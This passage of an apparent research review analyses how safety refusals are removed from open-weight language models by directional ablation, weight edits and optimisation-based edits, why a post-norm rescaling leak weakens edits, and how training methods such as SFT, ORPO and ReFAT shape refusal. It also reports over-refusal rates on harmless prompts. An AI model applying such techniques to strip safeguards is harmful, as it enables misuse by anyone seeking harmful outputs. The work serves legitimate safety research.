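Young identifies Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as post-norm models. In these models, an attention or MLP part multiplies its input $u$ by its output matrix to get $o = W_{\text{out}}u$. The model then divides $o$ by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. If $\gamma$ is the list of gains and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, the residual stream receives

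$$y = \gamma \odot \frac{o}{\mathrm{rms}(o)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(o) = \sqrt{\frac{o_1^2 + \dots + o_d^2}{d}}.$$

The component of $y$ along the refusal direction is therefore

$$\hat r^{\top}y = \frac{(\gamma \odot \hat r)^{\top}o}{\mathrm{rms}(o)}.$$

The weight edit makes $\hat r^{\top}o$ zero, but this formula contains $(\gamma \odot \hat r)^{\top}o$. That is a multiple of $\hat r^{\top}o$, and so also zero, if all the gains in $\gamma$ are equal, but it usually isn't zero if they differ.

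For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the refusal direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and an edited part outputs $(1,-1)$. The output's component along the refusal direction is $(1-1)/\sqrt{2} = 0$, as intended. The root mean square of $(1,-1)$ is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. But multiplying by gains of $(2,1)$ gives $(2,-1)$, which has a component of $(2-1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ along the refusal direction.

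Directional ablation avoids the problem because it acts after the rescaling. It subtracts the component of 0.71 along the direction from $(2,-1)$, which leaves $(1.5,-1.5)$, a vector with no component along that direction.

Dividing by the root mean square can make the leak larger. If the unedited part had output $(1.1, 0.9)$, almost entirely along the refusal direction, the edit would leave only $(0.1,-0.1)$. The division scales this back up to $(1,-1)$, and the gains turn it into $(2,-1)$ as before. The component along the refusal direction falls from about 2.2 in the unedited model to 0.71, so nearly a third remains after an edit that should have removed all of it.

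How much survives in a real model depends on how uneven the model's gains are. Young reports that both Gemma models have a few gains far from the rest, and that their gains vary more than the OLMo models' do. He derived the leak from the equations and did not measure it in running models.

The leak makes results on Gemma 2 hard to compare. The cone study ablated one averaged direction while Gemma 2 9B was running and succeeded on 79% of prompts. Young edited the weights of Gemma 2 27B with a difference-in-means direction, and refusals fell only from 88.3% to 73.8%. The models, prompts and judges also differ, so the leak may explain only part of that gap. None of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited belongs to a release on Young's list.

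Young's edits are incomplete in a second way, which affects all his models. Arditi and colleagues also edited the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, but Young's difference-in-means edit leaves it unchanged, so the residual stream can start out with some of the refusal direction in it.

### Whether later layers compensate

Refusal could also survive through self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a component that a researcher has removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in factual recall when they ablated one attention layer. It happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

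*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary pretraining text. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of different models, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied between heads. The study traces part of it to a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later layers only appear to repair the effect of an ablation. In their account, a later component always cancels a fixed proportion of an earlier one's effect, and ablating the earlier one stops the cancellation. If an early component adds 5 units towards some answer and a later one subtracts 0.4 units for each of them, the total is 3. Ablating the early component also ends the subtraction, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. Someone who expected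 a fall of 5 would conclude that the later layers had replaced 2 units. On a task about judging facts, in Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined followed this rule.

Under either account, removing a component has less effect than its size suggests. Ablating the refusal direction at every layer is different, because later layers can't write the direction back. They could restore refusal only by using a different direction or, in a post-norm model with edited weights, by writing along the original direction through the leak.

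*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders, comes closest to measuring self-repair in refusal. When the researchers ablated certain refusal features in early layers, previously inactive features in later layers became active and also contributed to refusal. In the study's example, the model answered the harmful request once both groups were ablated. The later features can't have been counteracting refusal while they were inactive, so the simplest version of Ahmad and colleagues' account doesn't cover this case. A fixed rule could still explain it if the early features normally suppress the later ones.

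Tan, in *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, reports "significant self-repair" of the refusal direction in a 2-billion-parameter model. Replacing the activations of one block at a time barely changed his refusal score, which he attributes partly to self-repair and partly to many components computing refusal together. He also found that the attention parts of layers 8, 11 and 12 write against the refusal direction, which would counteract components that write along it. This evidence is weak because it comes from an unreviewed application to a research training programme and uses a few pairs of prompts that differ by a single word.

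Neither result shows how much refusal returns in larger models or whether some model families restore it more than others. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) suggests, as a possible explanation, that later layers regenerate the refusal direction after an intervention, but it does not measure this.

A model may keep refusing after an edit because of redundancy rather than self-repair. A redundant model already has several routes to refusal before the edit, whereas self-repair is a response to it. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked refusal while fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3 8B for safety, and found several partly overlapping sets of components that could each support refusal. Counting the refusals left after an edit can't show whether they come from redundancy, self-repair or a poorly estimated direction.

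Developers can also train a model to compensate. *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026) describes a defence that finds the neurons that produce refusals and freezes them during preference training, so that other neurons have to learn to refuse. When the researchers removed the original neurons, the others still produced refusals, and repeated rounds of removal uncovered further sets of refusal neurons. The paper argues that ordinary RLHF and DPO may instead keep strengthening the same route, because they reward refusals however the model produces them. If so, two models trained with DPO could differ in how well they compensate purely by accident.

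### Five pairs of releases

If newer safety training spread refusal more widely, newer models should be harder to edit. The developer of Heretic, the editing tool that Young uses, claims that directional edits remove refusal easily from older models but often fail on the latest ones. He also claims that ARA, an optimisation-based edit he introduced, works well where directional edits fail.

Young's November 2026 study tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from one developer. The models in four pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth is a smaller Qwen pair. Every edit had a budget of 100 search trials and a limit of 0.1 on first-token KL divergence. The models answered 972 harmful test prompts with their reasoning modes switched off, and WildGuard judged the replies. Young predicted that the newer release would keep more refusals than the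 older one under every method.

The table shows the percentage of the 972 prompts that each model refused, with the older release first. The three directional edits are the plain difference-in-means edit, a refined version meant to do less damage to other abilities, and one that removes several directions, adapted from the method of Piras and colleagues.

| Pair | Unedited | Difference-in-means | Refined edit | Several directions | ARA |
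|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
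| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

None of the four larger pairs matches the prediction, because in each at least one edit left fewer refusals in the newer model. The small pair matched it, but the difference under ARA disappeared in a second run of the search.

The next table gives the change from the older to the newer release in percentage points. The directional figure averages the directional edits, including a fourth that Young ran only on the small pair. The adjusted column subtracts the difference between the unedited models, because a newer model that refused more before editing would probably refuse more afterwards.

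| Pair | Unedited models | Directional edits | Directional edits, adjusted | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | −2.4 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | +3.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | +36.0 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −19.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +0.9 | +14.2 |

Across the four larger pairs, directional edits left an average of 12.8 points more refusal in the newer release than in the older one. The 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5, so the average is little help in predicting the result for a fifth pair.

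#### OLMo

The OLMo pair fits the Heretic developer's claim best. The two models refused almost equally often before editing, but after the refined edit the older one refused 3.6% of prompts and the newer one refused 65.0%. ARA worked on both models.

The average increase of 36.9 points under directional edits has an interval from 22.1 to 51.7, which allows for variation between runs. It is the only unadjusted change in any pair that exceeded this variation under both of Young's ways of modelling it. Under one of them, it no longer does if the variation is as large as his ten repeated runs allow.

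The increase appears with a second scorer and across prompt sets, though its size varies. It was 32.3 points with the second judge, Qwen3Guard, and 45.2 points on the four public prompt sets. It was only 4.8 points on 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled, but many edited models refused none of those requests, which left little room for a difference. Among the prompts that each model had refused before editing, the share still refused afterward was 43.4 points higher for the newer release than for the older one.

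#### Gemma

In Gemma, the small directional increase came entirely from Young's own malicious-code prompts. The newer release kept 49.3 points more refusal on those prompts but 6.8 points less on the 772 public prompts. The unedited models show a similar split: Gemma 4's refusal rate was 27 points higher than Gemma 2's on the code requests and 5.7 points lower on the public ones. Google may have trained Gemma 4 harder on malicious code, but the comparison can't confirm this. An evaluator using only public prompts would have concluded that the newer Gemma was slightly easier to edit.

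One failed edit also shifts the average change for Gemma from −1.1 points to +4.7. After the difference-in-means edit, Gemma 4 31B refused 90.1% of prompts, slightly more than before. During the search, refusals on the tuning prompts stayed at 98% or above in every trial with a KL divergence below 3, which is thirty times the limit.

Gemma 4 refused only 0.6% of prompts after ARA, although it looks extremely resistant when judged by that edit alone. Difference-in-means has failed in a similar way on Gemma 3, possibly because a few very large activation values dominate the estimate. Young did not test this explanation on Gemma 4. The ARA result also has a weakness, because the exported model's KL divergence was 0.107 when Young remeasured it, just over the limit.

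#### Qwen and Mistral Small

The results for the larger Qwen pair contradict the developer's claim, at least in their point estimates. ARA left 34.4 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, while the directional edits left 10.7 points more, which is less than the gap between the unedited models. The ARA figure comes from one run per model. Another person's published ARA edit of the same newer Qwen, made with the same default settings, refused 26.4% of Young's prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's own edit. Architecture could also matter, since the newer Qwen models mix ordinary attention layers with linear attention layers.

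Before editing, the newer Mistral Small model's refusal rate is 17.9 points higher than its predecessor's, but the edits brought both models to about the same rate. Whatever Mistral AI changed to make the newer model refuse more often did not make its refusals harder to remove.

#### What counts as resistant

These results measure what one search found within a fixed budget. Young also tested eight edited models published by others. One, based on Olmo 3.1 32B, refused 0.7% of his prompts, compared with 10.8% for his own best edit. Another, based on Qwen3.8 27B, refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0%. Their average scores on ability tests stayed within a point of the original models', but their answers to harmless prompts differed more from the originals' than those of his own best edits did. Olmo 3.1's refusals were therefore hard to remove with the directional edits in this protocol, but not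 with every method.

The limit on KL divergence might also have affected some edits more than others. It restricted all eight ARA runs on the larger pairs but only 15 of the 24 directional ones. As a check, Young compared the releases at limits from 0.05 to 1.0, using keyword counts on the tuning prompts. The directional change kept its sign in all four larger pairs at every limit from 0.1 up. But the comparison between ARA and the directional edits reversed in Gemma at limits above 0.1, and in OLMo and Mistral Small at limits below 0.1.

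### Correcting for the rescaling

Two of the four larger pairs consist of post-norm models, and one of these is the only pair with a clear increase. The leak would distort the comparison between releases if it were larger in the newer one. To check, Young tested all four post-norm models with a version of the refined edit that accounts for the gains.

| Model | Refused after the refined edit | Refused after the corrected edit | Fall in points |
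|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.2% | 41.0% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.4% | 20.5% | 19.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.6% | 0.5% | 3.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 65.0% | 57.5% | 7.5 |

Refusals fell in all four models, and by more in the newer release of each pair, as expected if the leak weakens edits and is larger in the newer models. But each corrected edit comes from a single search, and none of the falls exceeds 26 points, Young's threshold for treating a difference between two runs as more than chance. The evidence that the leak matters is mainly that refusals fell in all four models.

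The correction narrows the gap between the two OLMo models only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so the leak is not the main reason Olmo 3.1 kept its refusals under the refined edit. With the correction, the newer Gemma model looks about 20 points easier to edit than the older one, instead of 5.

The corrected edit also did more damage. The average score on five ability tests fell by 21.4 points in Gemma 4 31B and by 8.1 in OLMo 2 32B. Both edits were within the limit on first-token KL divergence, so that check again failed to detect the harm. Gemma 4 may therefore have lost some of its refusals because the edit made it less capable overall.

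Young did not correct the plain difference-in-means edit or the edit with several directions for the leak, so it could still affect those results in Gemma and OLMo. He concludes that the control narrows the role of architecture but does not rule it out.

### What the OLMo pair says about Tülu-style training

The Allen Institute for AI made the OLMo models and Tülu 3, so comparing them might show whether the Tülu recipe makes refusals easy or hard to remove. This depends on how closely each release followed the recipe.

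*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute's report on the older family, describes the Tülu 3 sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, with adjusted settings and more data under permissive licences. It details the recipe for the 7B and 13B models and describes the 32B recipe as very similar. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, the 32B model's SFT mix has 866,138 prompts from the same 19 sources as the 939,344 prompts used for the 7B and 13B models. The differences are minor, such as the removal of instructions about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

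The newer family kept the order of the stages but changed the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning for its Instruct models, all on new datasets called Dolci. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect post-training data, retrained the 7B version on these datasets with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. Young also lists the Dolci SFT set as training data for Olmo 3.1.

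If Olmo 3.1 32B went through the same stages as Olmo 3, the two models in Young's pair would have nearly the same training label, such as "SFT + DPO + RL". Yet one refused 3.6% of prompts after the refined edit and the other refused 65.0%. Such a large difference would be evidence that the order of training stages does not determine how a model responds to directional edits.

The two releases have more closely matched architectures than any other pair in the study, with 64 layers, about 32 billion parameters and post-norm rescaling in both. But they differ in their base models, SFT data, preference data and reinforcement learning tasks, so comparing them can't identify what causes their results to differ.

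One architectural difference is that 48 of Olmo 3.1's layers let each token attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. Young's prompts are mostly short and he cut replies off at 512 tokens, so this restriction should seldom have applied during the test. Training differences are therefore a more likely explanation for this pair than for the others, but they could lie in pretraining as well as post-training.

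The SFT sets for both releases include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, so this data can't explain why the releases differ. The institute also used WildGuardMix to train WildGuard, Young's main judge. This overlap could make WildGuard's labels less independent of the OLMo models than of the others, so the similar result from the second judge is important.

Young suggests the same mechanism that Labunets found in OLMo 2 1B, where more varied refusal openings weakened single-direction ablation. If refusals in the Dolci data open in more ways than those in the older mix, this could explain why directional edits failed on Olmo 3.1 and ARA did not. Young did not measure how many directions refusal takes up in either model. Both datasets are public, so researchers could start by counting the distinct openings in each.

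Even if the explanation for OLMo is confirmed, it would apply only partly to Tülu 3. The institute built Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1, which does not rescale its outputs as OLMo 2 does, so the leak that weakens a weight edit in OLMo 2 does not occur in Tülu 3. The two models also had different pretraining. OLMo 2 is the closest published relative of Tülu 3 in post-training, but its refusal rates after weight edits can't be used to estimate Tülu 3's.

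## What changes when only the training changes

Released models, such as the two OLMo generations, differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of training. Experiments that train copies of one base model avoid most of this problem, because the copies start with the same weights, architecture and pretraining. Any later difference between them comes from post-training or from chance.

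Even when copies of a model differ only in their training, researchers may have changed the objective, the text of the examples, or the model's activations while it trained. A label such as "SFT" or "ORPO" identifies only the objective.

### Three kinds of training on three models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three copies each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained one copy with ordinary SFT, one with SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe (which they call reasoning-augmented SFT), and one with ORPO.

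Both kinds of SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, made up of 16,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO also needs rejected answers, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 BeaverTails prompts for it. They describe the training data as fixed across the three methods, but the ORPO training apparently included no everyday instructions. Any difference between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from the data.

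The two kinds of SFT are better matched, because they share their prompts and objective and differ only in the text of the answers. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the answers used for reasoning SFT. Nguyen and colleagues treat reasoning SFT as a separate training method, but it still trains the model to imitate example answers, so its effects are better described as effects of training content.

The Qwen copies may not have started from a base model. Nguyen and colleagues say that all the copies did, but they also call Qwen3 8B a reasoning model and say they switched its thinking mode on for reasoning SFT and off for the other two. A thinking mode normally comes from post-training. Qwen also refused 17% of the harmless prompts in XSTest before the new training, compared with 6% for Llama and less than 1% for Gemma.

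The table shows how the copies behaved without steering. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, and the StrongREJECT prompts combine direct requests with six kinds of disguise. Llama Guard 3 classified the replies to both sets of prompts as harmful or not. The researchers counted refusals on XSTest by matching phrases.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak: harmful replies | StrongREJECT: harmful replies | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
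|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
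| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO left the fewest harmful replies in every model, although its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT is negligible in Qwen. These figures contradict a summary in the paper's appendix, which says reasoning SFT produced the largest reduction. The ORPO copies trained on almost three times as many safety prompts, so ORPO's lead may not be due to the method.

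Adding reasoning to the SFT answers hardly changed the results on WildJailbreak, but it cut refusals of harmless prompts by 17 points in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 38 in Qwen. The training objective stayed the same, so most of this change must come from the content of the answers.

Some weaknesses came from the original model rather than the training. Before ORPO training, Qwen gave harmful replies to more than 70% of the StrongREJECT requests written in simple encodings, and afterward it still did so for 18% of the requests with their vowels removed. The ORPO-trained copies of Llama and Gemma resisted nearly every form of disguise. Each form was tested on only 60 prompts per model, so small differences mean little.

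### How similar the refusal directions are

Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer of each copy, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts from Arditi and colleagues' collection. In all three models, training turned the direction away from the original model's. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction.

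The similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions varied by layer and model. In Gemma, their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the late layers, while all three directions drew closer together in layers 13 to 21. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions drew closer in the middle layers, and in Llama this convergence was weakest. When the researchers re-estimated the directions on random resamples of the prompts, most estimates had a similarity above 0.9 with the originals, so noise in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the gaps. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen copies, however, the similarity was only 0.7 to 0.8.

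The comparison suggests that the answers a model is trained on affect its refusal direction more than the training objective does. ORPO used a different objective and different data from SFT, yet its direction stayed fairly close to the SFT direction. Reasoning SFT kept the SFT objective and prompts and changed only the answers, and its direction moved furthest away. The researchers, however, conclude that the training method shapes refusal, "not just data".

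They also compared how long the direction is at each layer. Activations grow from layer to layer, so they divided the direction's length by the average length of the activations:

$$s^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert r^{(l)}\rVert}{\frac{1}{2N}\Big(\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}}\lVert x^{(l)}(t)\rVert + \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}}\lVert x^{(l)}(t)\rVert\Big)}, \qquad N = 256.$$

With SFT and ORPO, this relative length peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama and 22 to 30 of Qwen. With reasoning SFT, it rose gradually and had no sharp peak in either model. In Gemma, the ORPO direction kept growing into the late layers.

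The rise may be gradual because, in a model trained to reason first, whether it will refuse is not yet settled at the end of the prompt. The Gemma and Qwen copies with reasoning SFT open their replies to both harmful and harmless prompts with a block of reasoning, so the first token is the same either way. Labunets linked the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B to training on the first reply token. In the Gemma and Qwen copies, training on that token would produce little difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The direction could be stronger at the end of the reasoning, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure it there. The explanation fits Llama less well, because its reasoning SFT copy often refused direct requests without writing any reasoning.

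### Which components carry refusal

To find the parts of each model that produce refusals, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced one part's activation with the activation from a harmless prompt. Let $L$ be the difference between the model's raw scores for its most probable refusal token and its most probable compliance token. The effect of the replacement is

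$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means the model responded as if the whole prompt were harmless. Parts with positive values therefore support refusal, and parts with negative values work against it.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head in layer 30 works against refusal (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 supports refusal (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
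| Gemma 2 9B | Similar positive effects in all the parts tested | The MLP in layer 39 works against refusal (−0.44), and the one in layer 37 supports it (+0.25) | Similar positive effects in all the parts tested |
| Qwen3 8B | Mostly MLPs, which support refusal | Mostly MLPs, with the one in layer 31 working against refusal (−0.36) | Mostly MLPs, with +0.48 in layer 32 |

In Llama, the most influential component was an attention head after SFT, but MLPs after reasoning SFT or ORPO. That head worked against refusal in all three versions, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. Qwen relied on MLPs regardless of training method, and its most influential attention head under ORPO reached only +0.19. The starting model therefore affected the pattern at least as much as the training method did.

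The ranking of parts is less certain in some copies than in others. Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts 1,000 times and measured how well each new ranking agreed with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Agreement was between 0.79 and 0.90 in Qwen, but only 0.45 for Gemma with SFT and 0.39 for Gemma with ORPO, where many parts had nearly equal effects. They examined individual parts only in the five layers with the largest effects, which were late layers, so they could have missed earlier parts that help form the refusal direction.

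### Steering at two sets of layers

The steering experiments add a multiple $\alpha$ of the refusal direction at five layers at a time. Nguyen and colleagues chose one set of layers where the direction was relatively longest, which they called recognition layers, and another where activation patching had the largest effect, which they called execution layers. The names come from a theory that a model first recognises harm and then carries out the refusal, but the researchers did not test whether the recognition layers recognise harm.

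The next table shows attack success and accuracy as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 20. Attack success is the share of 250 WildJailbreak prompts that drew a harmful reply. Accuracy is the share of 200 questions answered correctly from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and training | Layers | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
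| Gemma, SFT | Execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

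Steering at the recognition layers reduced attack success more than steering at the execution layers in three of the four copies. In the ORPO copy of Qwen, steering at the execution layers reduced it slightly more and left accuracy intact. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that recognition layers work consistently better.

The largest reduction in attack success was in the SFT copy of Qwen, but its accuracy also fell to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the harmful replies may have disappeared only because the model stopped writing sensible ones. At a strength of 10, however, steering this copy at the recognition layers cut attack success by 17 points with no loss of accuracy, while steering at the execution layers cut it by less than 2 points.

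In Gemma, steering at the recognition layers worked much better only for the copy with reasoning SFT. The ORPO copy had little room to improve because its attack success rate was only 3.2% before steering. In the reasoning SFT copy of Qwen, both criteria picked layers near the end of the model, so the distinction between them didn't help. Steering there lowered attack success by less than 2 points.

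Each result comes from a single run, and the scores at zero strength indicate how noisy the runs are. Adding zero times a vector should change nothing, yet the ORPO copy of Qwen scored 49.5% on the knowledge test in one set of runs and 57.0% in the other. The researchers attribute such differences to the software that inserts the vector. Differences of a few points between rows should therefore be given little weight.

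Llama responded worst. The table shows its accuracy under steering.

| Strength | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

A score far below 25% means the model had mostly stopped giving a usable answer. Accuracy was also low before steering. The ORPO copy scored barely above chance, so it had little ability for the test to measure, and the Llama results can't show which kind of training makes refusal easier to steer.

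Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety and general knowledge overlap more in Llama's activations than in Gemma's. A simpler explanation is that they did not adjust the steering strength $\alpha$ for each model. The same $\alpha$ causes a larger relative change in activations with small norms, so a strength of 10 may have been excessive for Llama and mild for Gemma.

Steering single attention heads also did not work reliably in either model the researchers tried. Gemma's SFT copy barely responded to the steering, and pushing its ORPO copy away from refusal slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers attribute the SFT result to the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues described, though they did not measure self-repair. Llama repeated the question even at zero steering strength, so at least part of its failure came from the software.

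Nearly all of this steering pushes the models towards refusal. Nguyen and colleagues steered two copies away from it to reduce over-refusal. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 31.6% to 20.4% in the ORPO copy of Gemma and from 63.6% to 44.0% in the SFT copy of Qwen. Attack success rose by less than a point in the Gemma copy and by 8.4 points in the Qwen copy. They never ablated the direction, so the study does not measure how easily refusal can be removed after each kind of training.

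It also has no copy trained with plain DPO or with RLHF, so it doesn't test Young's idea that DPO alone produces fragile refusals. The researchers left out methods that generate new data during training because these would make it impossible to match the data. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares SFT, DPO and ORPO on the same models, but these models read images, and refusing means declining a question that the image can't settle. In one condition, the DPO copy of InternVL3 8B refused about 70% of 900 questions, compared with 98% for SFT and 97% for ORPO. This is a reason not to treat DPO and ORPO as interchangeable, but the result may not carry over to refusals of harmful requests.

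### Moving a direction between base, SFT and instruct models

Another way to study training is to take the refusal direction from one version of a model and use it on another. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the SFT-only checkpoint from Tülu 3, and Meta's Instruct model.

The SFT and Instruct versions come from separate training runs that started from the same base model. Meta didn't use the Tülu recipe for its Instruct model, so the two versions differ in data and developer as well as in the number of training stages.

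The researchers chose each version's direction using the procedure of Arditi and colleagues. They then ablated directions on 100 harmful prompts, added them on 100 harmless ones, and counted the replies that opened with a refusal phrase.

| Prompts and edit | Base | SFT (Tülu 3) | Instruct (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no edit | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction ablated | 17% | 79% | 1% |
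| Harmful, SFT direction ablated | Not tested | Own direction | 36% |
| Harmful, base direction ablated | Own direction | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no edit | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, SFT direction added | Not tested | Own direction | 98% |
| Harmless, base direction added | Own direction | 85% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction did not help remove refusal from either trained version, and its cosine similarity with their refusal directions was very low. In contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed with training, and the base model's version worked almost as well in the trained models as their own. Post-training seems to preserve some directions but replace the one for refusal.

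Part of the difference may come from how the directions were measured. All three come from layer 11 but from different tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of token affects whether a direction reflects harmfulness or refusal. The base model also refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so its difference-in-means direction, like Zephyr's, may reflect harmfulness more than refusal.

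When Du and colleagues added the base direction to the SFT model, it refused 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model and 8% for Instruct with the same direction added. They call the result abnormal and suggest that the SFT model may be more prone to refuse in general, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in Instruct. But DPO can't have reduced it in the way they describe, because Instruct did not start from this SFT model. Meta's SFT data could equally explain the difference.

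Adding random vectors of the same length would help to interpret the 85%. If they also made the Tülu model refuse, the 85% would be evidence that the model is sensitive to added vectors in general, not that it uses the base model's direction. This is a real possibility, given the effect of random ablations on Tülu 3 after DPO.

The SFT model was also hard to edit with its own direction, as ablation cut its refusals only from 99% to 79%. Ablating the same direction in Instruct cut refusals from 98% to 36%, so the estimate was good enough to remove most refusals from another model. The Tülu SFT model may have other mechanisms for refusal that one direction doesn't cover. Labunets' comparison of OLMo 2 1B checkpoints is consistent with this, though the data changed there too.

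Du and colleagues repeated the ablation on two other families. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the instruct model's own direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 0%, while ablating the base model's direction left them at 87%. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, the instruct direction cut refusals from 85% to 4%, and the base direction cut them to 13%. The base direction thus removed most refusals in the small Qwen model, although the researchers conclude that base directions do not transfer successfully in either family. Post-training therefore appears to change the refusal direction more in some families than in others.

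### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Developers can also train a model so that ablation works less well. They can erase the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway, so that it must learn to refuse by other means.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of prompt-based attack all moved chat models' activations away from the refusal direction. Restoring the usual component along that direction stopped the attacks from working. They concluded that ablating the direction during training could stand in for many attacks at once.

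Their method, called ReFAT, pairs each harmful request with a refusal and ablates the direction with probability $p$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y \mid x)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{abl}}$ is the model with its refusal direction removed, and $y$ is a refusal in the first two terms and a helpful answer in the third. The last term keeps the model useful. Because the direction changes with the weights, the researchers recomputed it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless ones that sound risky.

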